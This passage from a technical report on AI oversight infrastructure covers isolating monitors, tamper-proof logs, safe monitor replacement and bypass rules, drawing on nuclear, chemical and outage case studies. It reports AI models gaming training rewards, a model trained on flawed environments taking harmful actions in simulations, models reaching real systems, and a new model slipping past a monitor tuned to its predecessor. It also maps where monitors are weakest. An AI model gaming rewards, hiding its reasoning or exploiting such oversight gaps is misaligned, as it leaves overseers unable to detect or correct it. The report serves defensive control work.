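With Guillotine, the model and its oversight no longer share a processor or memory, but they still depend on the same chip manufacturer, data centre and administrators. Mickens and colleagues expect the design to make models more expensive to run but don't estimate by how much. GPUs do most of the computation in a language model, so sending every GPU request through a supervising core could slow the model considerably. The paper describes no prototype and reports no tests.

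AI companies have built simpler forms of isolation. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 post that its clusters now block outgoing traffic by default and that it had retired some shared internal services. It also asks outside testers to keep the model's API keys outside the test environment so the model can't use them. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether its monitors have their own power, logins or network.

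### Separate power, communications and providers

If the agent runs on one machine, a separate power supply for its monitor helps little, because a power cut stops the agent anyway. Separate power, from batteries or a generator, is more useful for the log store, the management network and the engineers' own equipment. Engineers need these to find out what the agent did and to check jobs it started elsewhere.

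Staff also need a way to reach one another. They can use mobile phones and a satellite link without the company's network, as long as the phone numbers aren't stored only in the staff directory. Mobile masts need power, and many have backup batteries that last only a few hours. Two internet providers may rent fibre in the same cable, so a company has to ask them about the physical route before it counts them as separate.

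A monitor that runs on a different cloud provider from the agent does not depend on the agent's provider for its control plane, login system or billing. A backup with another provider let the Australian fund recover after Google Cloud deleted its infrastructure. If the monitor also uses another developer's model, it no longer depends on the same model servers and may make fewer of the same mistakes as the agent.

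This is also among the most expensive options, because the company pays to send transcripts to the second provider and needs staff who know both systems. It also has to trust another firm with its code. Different providers can still fail at the same time if they depend on the same software supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in several companies' clouds.

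### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones before a set date. Cloud companies sell storage with this property. Engineers can also give each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. A company that keeps the log in another account or with another provider can still read it after losing the agent's cluster.

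The program that fills the log has to run near the agents, and the log will lack anything that program fails to record. If the program can't reach the log, it has to store entries locally until it can. Suppose the agents produce 1,000 transcripts a minute, of 100 kilobytes each. An hour of transcripts then needs 6 gigabytes, and a 100-gigabyte store lasts almost 17 hours. After that, the company has to pause the agents or lose records. Logs that nobody can delete also cause a privacy problem, because if an agent copies a customer's password by mistake, the password stays in the log.

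One-way links, often called data diodes, protect a log further. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no fibre for the return direction. Nobody on the agent's side can log in to the store, because a login needs replies. The receiving program must still reject everything except new entries, because the link could also carry a delete command.

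The sender on a one-way link gets no replies, so it can't tell whether a message arrived. It can number its messages and send each one twice. If each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of getting lost, independently of the other, both copies are lost for about one message in a million, and the receiver can detect the loss from the missing number. A monitor on the receiving end can't block anything over this link, so the setup suits reviewing actions after they happen. If the monitor's alarms need to stop the agent, they need another path.

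### What nuclear plants must separate

Nuclear engineers have worked with formal separation rules for decades. A reactor's control system keeps it at the desired power, and its protection system shuts it down when a measurement crosses a limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) reproduces Criterion 24, the federal rule on separating the two. If any part of the control system fails, or if a protection part that both systems use fails or is taken out of service, the reactor must still have "a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" for protection. A copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile still listed the criterion in August 2026.

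The criterion permits sharing but requires more redundancy. Suppose a protection system shuts down a plant when two temperature sensors detect overheating. It needs three sensors so that one can fail. If the control system also uses one of them, the protection system needs a fourth, because it has to tolerate another failure even after losing the shared sensor.

IEEE 603, a standard from an international engineering association that US regulations incorporate, requires that no credible failure in a plant's ordinary systems keep the connected safety system from doing its job. NRC's *Guidance on Application and Qualification of Isolation Devices* (2016) explains how plants can meet this requirement with isolation devices, such as relays and optical couplers, which pass a signal but block an electrical fault. The device counts as part of the safety system and can't rely on ordinary power to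 block faults. To test it, engineers apply the worst credible voltage and current to the ordinary side and check that the safety side still works. A correction sheet from IEEE (1995) allows plants to use a probability assessment to exclude failures that aren't credible.

Electrical isolation doesn't stop one system from sending bad data to another. In its draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), written for the standard's 2018 edition, the NRC therefore asks plants to ensure that a fault in one system's data can't spread to another's safety functions. The NRC mentions a hardware one-way link as one acceptable way to block unauthorised electronic access.

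Separate equipment of the same design can still fail together. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, both breakers that should have shut down the reactor failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators shut it down by hand within half a minute. US rules now require certain reactors to have a second shutdown system of a different design. The second system has to be independent only from the sensors' output onward, so the two systems may use the same sensors.

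For newer reactor designs with digital protection, NRC staff also want a different means of protection wherever one common fault could disable a safety function. This backup may use ordinary equipment if its quality is good enough. The control room must also have manual controls that don't depend on the safety computer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports general agreement that a backup of a different design can deal with specific events of this kind, but countries disagree about whether the backup should be programmable.

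Similarly, a company could back up a language-model monitor with a few lines of conventional code that block any command deleting more than ten jobs. The code couldn't determine whether the jobs were dead, but it would stop the coding agent from deleting forty of them while the model servers were down.

The amount of separation needed also depends on the hazard. In its guidance for research reactors and other facilities that don't generate electricity, the NRC assumes that most of them can keep the risk to the public acceptably small without separating the protection system from other systems.

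### What chemical plants must separate

IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, similarly distinguishes a plant's ordinary control system from its safety instrumented system. The control system might keep a tank at 80 degrees, while the safety system has its own sensors, computer and valves and shuts off the heat at 100. Unless the control system meets the standard, the plant has to keep it separate enough that its faults can't compromise the safety functions. The two systems may exchange operating data, for example to display the safety system's readings in the control room.

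The standard also lets the control and safety systems share a device in some cases, but it restricts sharing one whose failure would both cause the danger and disable the response. For example, if the control system heats the tank through a steam valve and the valve sticks open, a safety system that relies on the same valve can't stop the overheating. The plant therefore needs a second valve, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

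If a faulty status service reports forty live jobs as dead, an AI agent will ask to delete them, and a monitor that consults the same service will approve the request. Giving the monitor its own servers wouldn't help. It needs another way to check whether the jobs are running, such as looking for results they wrote in the past hour.

Other parts of these nuclear rules apply less well to AI. A reactor's protection system needs a limited set of measurements, each of which can cross an isolation device as a simple signal, but an AI monitor needs long transcripts, whose text can mislead it no matter how well its hardware is isolated. Nuclear engineers also design for a defined list of accidents, and AI companies don't yet have such a list.

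### Can separation make oversight worse?

A monitor on separate machines may have less information than one on the agent's machine. Transcripts contain only what the agent's software recorded, which may not include a program that the agent left running in the background. Guillotine lets the supervising cores read the model's memory, but raw memory is hard to interpret. A more practical arrangement is to run a small data collector on the agent's machine, outside the sandbox, and evaluate the data elsewhere. The collector is still a shared dependency, like a shared sensor in a reactor, but the company can check its data against an independent record, such as the cluster's own list of deleted jobs.

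Separate infrastructure also adds parts that can fail. Suppose a monitor that checks actions before they run has its own network, login system, name lookup, configuration service and power, each available 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail at different times, at least one is down for about 44 hours a year. A fail-closed monitor would block the agent's deletions during those hours, even though the agent's own equipment was working. If the monitor shared all five with the agent, many of its outages would coincide with the agent's, when there would be little to block.

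Sharing is therefore sometimes safer, as with power on a single machine. Separation is worthwhile when the monitor can lose the resource while the agent keeps running, as with name lookup, logins and log storage. Where extra downtime is a problem, the company can give the permission check two independent routes to a monitor. If each route is down 0.5 percent of the time, both are down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year.

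Emergency routes also decay when nobody uses them. A phone contract lapses, a certificate expires, or the only person who knows the password leaves. Rehearsed outages help, but regular use exposes such faults sooner. For example, engineers could do their weekly restarts through the management network. Amazon's reserved machines avoid much of this problem because they handle normal traffic every day, so a fault shows up before an emergency.

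Staff are harder to duplicate. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. Many companies will have the same few engineers repair the service, read the alerts and decide whether to stop the agents. A company can at least assign one person during each outage to watch the agents and do no repair work. It can also make the pause automatic, so that stopping the agents doesn't depend on a busy engineer.

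In nearly every design, the monitor and the agent still share software suppliers, because they usually run on the same operating system. Using two different systems would protect against a bug in one of them, but staff would have to learn and update both. Updating the agent's machines and the monitor's on different days takes much less work and would catch many faulty updates before they reach both, but it would not protect against an old bug that the same event triggers in both.

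The problem of relying on a shared clock has a fairly complete solution. If every machine takes the time from one server and that server jumps an hour ahead, all the leases could expire at once, and if it jumps back an hour, agents could keep running for an extra hour. Engineers can avoid both problems by timing leases and heartbeats with a counter on each machine that measures elapsed time and ignores corrections to the clock. They then need the shared clock only for dating log entries.

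### Choosing a separation for each layer

The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the company with the coding agent, assuming it owns the servers in its cluster and can afford a few of these measures.

| Layer | Separation | What it still shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Own process outside the sandbox, with stored rules | Machine, operating system, power |
| Before-the-act monitor | Small cluster in the same building, with reserved machines and stored addresses | Building, power, local network, software suppliers |
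| Logging | Collector on the agent's machine, append-only store with a cloud provider | Machine, internet connection |
| After-the-act monitor | Runs beside the log store and uses another developer's model | Collector, internet connection, some types of mistake |
| Human review | Own login system, alerts by phone from an outside service | Staff |
| Shutdown mechanism | Leases, plus management controllers on a separate network with a mobile link | Circuit board, power feed, staff |

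The permission check stays on the agent's machine because the two should stop together. The before-the-act monitor stays in the same building as the agents for the same reason, and so that it can answer quickly. It has its own control plane because the agents could keep working after theirs failed. The log is kept with a separate provider because it has to survive the loss of the whole building. The after-the-act monitor can run there too, because a short delay in its checks does less harm.

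If name lookup now fails, both monitors keep working from stored addresses. If the login system fails, engineers can't send the usual stop command, but they can cut the power through the management controllers, which have their own accounts. If the building loses power, the agent stops, and the outside log still contains everything that arrived before the outage.

A broken internet connection is harder to handle. The agents keep running, the before-the-act monitor still blocks dangerous commands, and the collector stores its transcripts locally, but the after-the-act monitor receives nothing. The company has to decide how long to accept this. An hour may be reasonable if the agent tidies up test jobs, but if it orders medicines, the company should probably pay for a second connection.

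The collector is the weakest remaining part, because the outside log and the monitor that reviews actions afterward both rely on it. Checking its output against the cluster's list of deleted jobs works only if that list doesn't come from the same collector.

If the company can afford only two of these measures, the outside log and the management network are good choices. It can rent the log storage, and its servers probably already have management controllers. Together, the two measures let engineers stop the agent when the cluster's control plane is down and find out afterwards what it did. They don't prevent the first bad deletion, so the permission check is still needed for that.

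## How can an oversight component be replaced or disabled while the AI system keeps running?

Engineers will eventually have to update, repair or replace every oversight layer. The safest way is to pause the agents first, because a paused agent can't delete anything while nobody is watching. Pausing works for a coding agent if the job takes twenty minutes, but it is harder if the change takes weeks or if a hospital depends on the agent's orders. Engineers then have to change the oversight while the agents work. They may also need a bypass, which means switching a layer off temporarily without replacing it.

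### Replacing a monitor step by step

Suppose the company wants a newer before-the-act monitor. Engineers first run the new monitor in "shadow" beside the old one. Both read every request, but only the old one can block anything, and the software records what the new one would have done. The engineers learn whether the new monitor can handle the load, but they have to run two monitors during this period.

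They then compare the two monitors' decisions. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because if the old monitor flags one request in 200, a new monitor that never flags anything would agree with it 99.5 percent of the time. Having people read the requests that only one monitor flagged is more useful. Suppose reviewers confirm 40 real problems among the old monitor's flags and 45 among the new one's, with 30 on both lists. The new monitor caught three-quarters of the problems that the old one found. If it catches the same share of all problems, there were 45 / 0.75 = 60 in total. The two monitors found 55 between them, so both missed the same five. The true total is probably higher, because monitors tend to miss the same things.

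Real problems may be too rare for this comparison, so the team also needs planted examples. To be 95 percent confident that the new monitor misses at most one percent of a given type of dangerous request, the team needs to plant about 300 examples and see the monitor catch every one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The new monitor can then take over in stages, such as 1 percent of the agents' sessions, then 10, then 50, then all of them. Each stage should last longer than the longest known delay before a fault becomes visible. In OpenAI's telemetry rollout, cached DNS answers hid the damage for about 20 minutes while the change kept spreading. Engineers should assign each session to only one of the two monitors, so that the monitor sees it from start to finish.

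When engineers replace a monitor, the old one may be holding three deletions for approval and a dozen flags for review. If they just shut it down, those flags could disappear. *Design and Analysis of a Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) addresses a similar problem, changing the servers of a MongoDB database while it runs. Its protocol has to deactivate the old configuration and transfer its state to the new one. A monitor's state consists of the held requests, the waiting flags, and whatever it has stored about sessions in progress. If engineers count these items before and after the transfer, they will notice if one is missing.

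The company should also keep the old monitor running for a while so that engineers can return to it. They should decide beforehand what would make them do so, such as the new monitor missing a planted event. Anthropic did a similar rollback during training in February 2026, when its staff saw signs that a model was gaming its rewards. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behaviour.

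Engineers retire the old monitor last, and they should withdraw its authority to approve anything before they shut it down, because a slow program can act on outdated instructions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the company's large outage of October 2025 to such a delay. Several copies of one program updated the network addresses of a database service, and each copy checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy was delayed so long that it overwrote a much newer plan, which another copy had installed in the meantime. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the database without an address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. To avoid a similar fault, the permission check should compare a monitor's version number with the current one each time it accepts a verdict.

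A retired component also has to be removed from every server. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on an old trading function, and the eighth server still had that function. That server sent out large numbers of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to undo the change by removing the new software from the other seven servers, but this started the old function there too.

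### When is it safe to switch?

A monitor that changes during a review can approve something that neither version would have approved. Suppose the old monitor first checks whether the forty jobs are dead and then whether the engineer's team owns them, while the new one makes the same checks in the opposite order. If engineers switch monitors after the first check, the new monitor continues with its own second check, so both monitors check whether the jobs are dead and neither checks who owns them.

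*The evolving philosophers problem* (Kramer and Magee, 1990) defines a condition called quiescence, in which a component can be replaced without interrupting a transaction, meaning an exchange of messages that has to finish as a whole. A component is quiescent when it isn't taking part in any transaction and won't start one, and when no other component has started or will start a transaction that needs it. To reach this state, engineers tell the component, and everything that could send it work, to finish current transactions and start no new ones. The components must still answer requests that belong to unfinished transactions, or two of them could wait for each other forever.

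*Autonomous Reconfiguration Procedures for EJB-based Enterprise Applications* (2018) explains that quiescence allows the old component to be removed and the new one started in a state consistent with the rest of the system. The component's database is also not in use during quiescence, so engineers can safely change or move it.

In the running example, the agents would have to stop making new requests until the monitor had finished its current reviews. The wait is short if the longest review takes two minutes. But if a deletion is waiting for an engineer who has gone home, the monitor won't be quiescent until morning unless someone cancels or transfers the request.

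Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) argued in *Tranquility* that quiescence is stricter than necessary and disrupts the system too much. Under their weaker condition, engineers can replace a component during a transaction that hasn't used it yet or won't use it again. For example, a session in which the agent has only read logs and hasn't sent the monitor any requests wouldn't delay the switch. But a busy component may never meet this condition, so engineers still need quiescence as a fallback.

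Another approach is to check what has already happened against the new rules before switching. *An Empirical Comparison of Formalisms for Modelling and Analysis of Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2016) gives an example from order processing, in which the new rules let a company reject an order only after the order fails a supplier or credit check. If staff have already rejected an order without either failure, its history doesn't fit the new rules, and switching is unsafe. The order could have moved over safely before the rejection. Similarly, a session could move to the new monitor if the new rules would have allowed everything the old monitor has approved in it so far. Other sessions would finish under the old monitor.

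A new alarm threshold needs the same comparison and rollback option as a new monitor, because the threshold determines what the monitor blocks. This is true even though a threshold is technically just a parameter. The 2018 work on reconfiguration describes a fast strategy that engineers can use to adjust parameters, but it doesn't always keep a system consistent.

Replacing a component that votes with others can also let two majorities make conflicting decisions. Suppose three services, A, B and C, renew the agents' leases, and any two of them can approve a renewal. Engineers replace C with D in one step, but some machines still have the old list. A and C could then keep an agent running on a machine with the old list, while B and D reject the renewal. The MongoDB protocol prevents this by requiring any majority of the old group to share at least one member with any majority of the new group,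 a rule adopted from the earlier Raft protocol. Engineers can satisfy the rule by first adding D, so that three of the four services must agree, and then removing C.

### A simple controller in reserve

Even a careful comparison can miss a fault in the new monitor. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could upgrade the control software of a running machine without fully trusting the upgrade. The new, complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly checked controller stands by. A small program switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a condition from which that controller couldn't recover. The new software can therefore contain mistakes without causing an accident, as long as the simple controller and the switching program are correct.

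The company could use its short conventional rule, which blocks any command that deletes more than ten jobs, as the simple controller. If the new monitor stops answering or misses a planted event, the permission check applies the rule and holds other irreversible actions for a person. The company also has to work out when to switch. Suppose staff can restore at most 100 deleted jobs a day, the agents can delete five a minute, and the switch takes two minutes. The software should then switch once the day's deletions reach

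100 − 5 × 2 = 90

For an aircraft or a robot arm, engineers can often calculate from physics which conditions the simple controller can recover from, but no comparable calculation exists for an agent that can run any code. Deleted jobs are easy to count, but if the agent posts a password on a public website, no backup controller can make the password secret again.

### A new agent model needs a recalibrated monitor

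A company can also weaken its oversight by upgrading the agent's model, even if it leaves every oversight component unchanged. The agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor is still tuned to the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues call this "model swap discontinuity" and think it could happen when staff get a new model before anyone has fully tested it or updated the monitors. Code review has the same weakness, because its requirements are also based on the old model's abilities.

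An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the monitor scores each transcript for risk and flags those above 67. With the old model, dangerous transcripts average 80 and ordinary ones average 40, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The monitor then misses about 10 percent of the dangerous transcripts and flags 0.35 percent of the ordinary ones. The new model explains its actions more smoothly, so its dangerous transcripts average only 70, and the monitor misses 38 percent of them. Hardly anyone would notice, because nearly all the flags come from ordinary transcripts, and the number of those flags barely changes.

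Engineers could lower the threshold to 57, which would bring the miss rate back to 10 percent. But the monitor would then flag 4.5 percent of ordinary transcripts, about 13 times as many as before, so the company would need more reviewers or a better monitor.

A company should treat a model upgrade as a change to the control stack. Before giving the new model the old one's permissions, engineers can run it on recorded tasks in a sandbox, plant dangerous actions in its sessions, and measure how many the monitor catches. Until the test results are good enough, the company should follow Carlucci and colleagues' requirement to strengthen safeguards that don't match the model's abilities or restrict the model. If the mismatch has already caused losses, they want the company to halt the model and validate the safeguards against the abilities it has shown before running it again.

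It also helps to change one thing at a time. If the company upgrades the agent and the monitor on the same day and the number of flags halves, nobody can tell whether the agent has improved or the monitor has got worse. The agent and monitor automatically change together if they use the same model and the company upgrades it everywhere at once.

### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

A company can pause all changes instead of managing each one. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. In these environments, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when its work meets certain criteria. They aren't oversight layers, but they also evaluate what a model does, and a faulty one can teach the model to cheat.

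Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Its automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and problems were accumulating. The company had also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. It avoids training on this reasoning because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

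During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process, and wrote a specification that all environments and rewards must follow. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from rewards a model could game to tasks that didn't work. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before entering another training run.

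The main advantage of a freeze is that test results stay valid. If a team needs a month to check 1,000 environments and colleagues change 50 of them a day, many results are out of date before the team finishes. A freeze doesn't remove existing faults, though, and it can delay urgent repairs. Anthropic's post doesn't say that training stopped during the freeze, so a flawed environment could presumably still affect a model until somebody flagged it.

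Re-certification also depends on the people who do it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer, and that other flaws had gone undetected. The company suspects that these faults contributed to the later incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems. In an experiment, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model was willing to take harmful actions to complete its tasks. None of the public models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. This supports re-certification, although flaws were far more concentrated in the experiment than they would be in a normal training run.

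A freeze should end when the work is done, which may be before or after the planned date. Anthropic applied the same rule to another measure that spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. After the July incidents, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had restarted most training by the end of August, but kept some environments paused until a person could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

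### Rules for a bypass

Chemical plants and nuclear reactors regularly run with a protective device switched off so that technicians can test or repair it. IEC 61511, the process safety standard, allows this only if other measures reduce the risk enough during the bypass. Operators must also know how long the bypass may last and what to do before they end it. In American nuclear plants, IEEE 603 requires the control room to show continuously that a protective function is bypassed. Reactor licences limit how long a plant may run with a protection channel out of service, often to hours or days.

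The same rules work for software:

| Rule | In a plant | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A responsible person approves the bypass, and a key or password protects the switch | Two engineers approve it, and the agent's credentials can't change it |
| Substitute protection | An operator watches the gauge, with a manual shutdown within reach | A person approves every irreversible action |
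| Time limit | The permit states when the bypass ends | The setting expires and protection returns automatically |
| Visible status | A display in the control room shows the bypass | A dashboard lists every bypass with its owner and age |
| Test on return | Technicians check that the device works again | A planted deletion has to produce a block and an alert |

A bypass without these safeguards is easy to forget. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, closed valves blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes of the accident. Staff had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag covered one of the status lights. An official inquiry concluded that the delay added to the operators' confusion but didn't significantly affect the outcome.

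Software engineers usually bypass a component with a flag, a stored setting that a program reads while it runs. An ordinary flag stays set until somebody changes it. A safer design stores an expiry time with the flag, and the permission check skips the monitor only if it finds a valid, unexpired flag. If the flag is missing or the configuration service is down, the monitor stays on. Extending the bypass requires a new approval. The monitor may turn back on before the repair is finished and block legitimate work, but people will quickly notice that.

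Blocking and logging need separate switches. The flag behind Anthropic's classifier gap disabled both. If a monitor raises too many false alarms, engineers can turn off only its blocking and check the logs later to see what it would have blocked. If they are moving the log store, they can turn off only the logging. Each switch should cover as little as possible, such as one rule on one cluster.

### What a bypass costs

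Protective systems often have three channels, each of which measures the danger separately, and act when at least two agree. Suppose three monitors check every deletion and the permission check blocks it if at least two object. Each monitor misses a dangerous deletion with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The deletion gets through if exactly two monitors miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

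Engineers now take one monitor out for repair. If the permission check still needs two objections, both remaining monitors have to catch the deletion. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

This is about 67 times as high as before, and higher than with a single monitor. If either of the two monitors can block the deletion alone, the deletion gets through only when both miss it, which has a probability of 0.01² = 0.0001. That is lower than with all three monitors, but the two monitors wrongly stop more legitimate deletions. The table assumes that each monitor also wrongly objects to one legitimate deletion in a hundred.

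| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous deletion | Blocks a legitimate deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Three monitors, two must object | 0.000298 | 0.000298 |
| Two monitors, both must object | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two monitors, either can object | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |

Nuclear operators can choose between these arrangements. If they put the missing channel into its tripped state, it counts as a vote for shutdown, so one more vote is enough. The company could do the same for deletions, which can usually wait. Carlucci and colleagues warn that false stops also erode trust and make people less likely to issue or obey a justified stop later.

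A short bypass adds little to the risk over a year, even in the worse arrangement. Eight hours are about 0.09 percent of a year, so the average probability of a miss rises from 0.000298 to 0.000316, or by 6 percent. About 17 such bypasses in a year would double it. But if someone forgets to end the bypass and an audit finds it six months later, the average for the year is about 0.0101, or 34 times the normal figure.

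Forgotten bypasses can therefore account for most of the risk even if they are rare. Suppose a team makes one eight-hour bypass a month and forgets to remove one in a hundred, leaving it in place for half a year. The planned hours add about 0.0002 to the average yearly probability of a miss, and the forgotten bypasses add about 0.0012. A bypass flag that expires removes most of the risk from forgotten bypasses.

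These figures hold only if the monitors fail independently and dangerous deletions are equally likely at any time. With a β of 0.1, the normal probability of a miss is 0.00124, and the bypass raises it to 0.0189, about 15 times as high. Timing can also make an eight-hour bypass much riskier. Even with independent monitors, if a tenth of the year's dangerous deletions happen during those hours, perhaps because the repair disrupts the agents, the average probability rises to about 0.0023, nearly eight times the normal figure for independent monitors. It is safer to schedule the work for a quiet period and restrict the agents until it is finished.

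### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives two technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

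Uber's system replaced only some of the lost protection. It limited how hard the car would brake, and it didn't brake hard at all if hard braking wouldn't prevent the collision. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm or to let the human operator take over. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. In Tempe, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and kept changing its classification of her. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, waited one second, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

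The operator was the remaining protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also weakened this protection by cutting the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera that faced the operator.

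Volvo simulated how its own braking would have responded. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre recreated the situation on a test track with a real car and a dummy. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency, so Volvo's braking could stay on. The cars had two operators again, and a camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had had no deadline for resolving the conflict because the bypass was part of the car's design and had no end date.

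An AI company that relies on human approval while a monitor is off has a similar weakness. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so a reliable agent makes its reviewer less attentive. An engineer who approves deletions has more time than a driver, but the company should still plant a few dangerous requests to check that the reviewer catches them.

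### AWS, 20 October 2025

Engineers sometimes disable a protective component because it is causing the harm. During the October 2025 outage, AWS had trouble with its load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many machines. An automatic health check removes machines that don't respond properly. According to AWS, new machines entered service that morning before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines sometimes failed the check and kept dropping out and coming back.

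The changing results overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. This triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from an Availability Zone that appears to have failed, and took working capacity out of service. Customers had connection errors from 5:30 am Pacific time, and AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service and resolved the errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 pm, shortly after the underlying fault ended.

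This bypass lasted about four and a half hours and met several of the rules. It was narrow, because the engineers disabled the automatic response and AWS doesn't report that they also turned off the health checks. It also ended soon after it was no longer needed. AWS doesn't mention a substitute, so if a zone had really failed during those hours, engineers would presumably have had to redirect its traffic by hand.

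AWS also turned off, worldwide, the automation that caused the faulty address record, and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning it back on. When nobody knows how long a repair will take, it makes sense to end a bypass when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The bypass still needs regular reviews, or people may forget it.

AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. An AI company could similarly limit how many agents a monitor may pause without a person's confirmation, so that a faulty monitor can't stop them all. This limit would suit agents that order medicine, because stopping them can harm patients. It would be a mistake for most coding agents, because the monitor should be able to pause all of them immediately if a fault makes hundreds start deleting live jobs.
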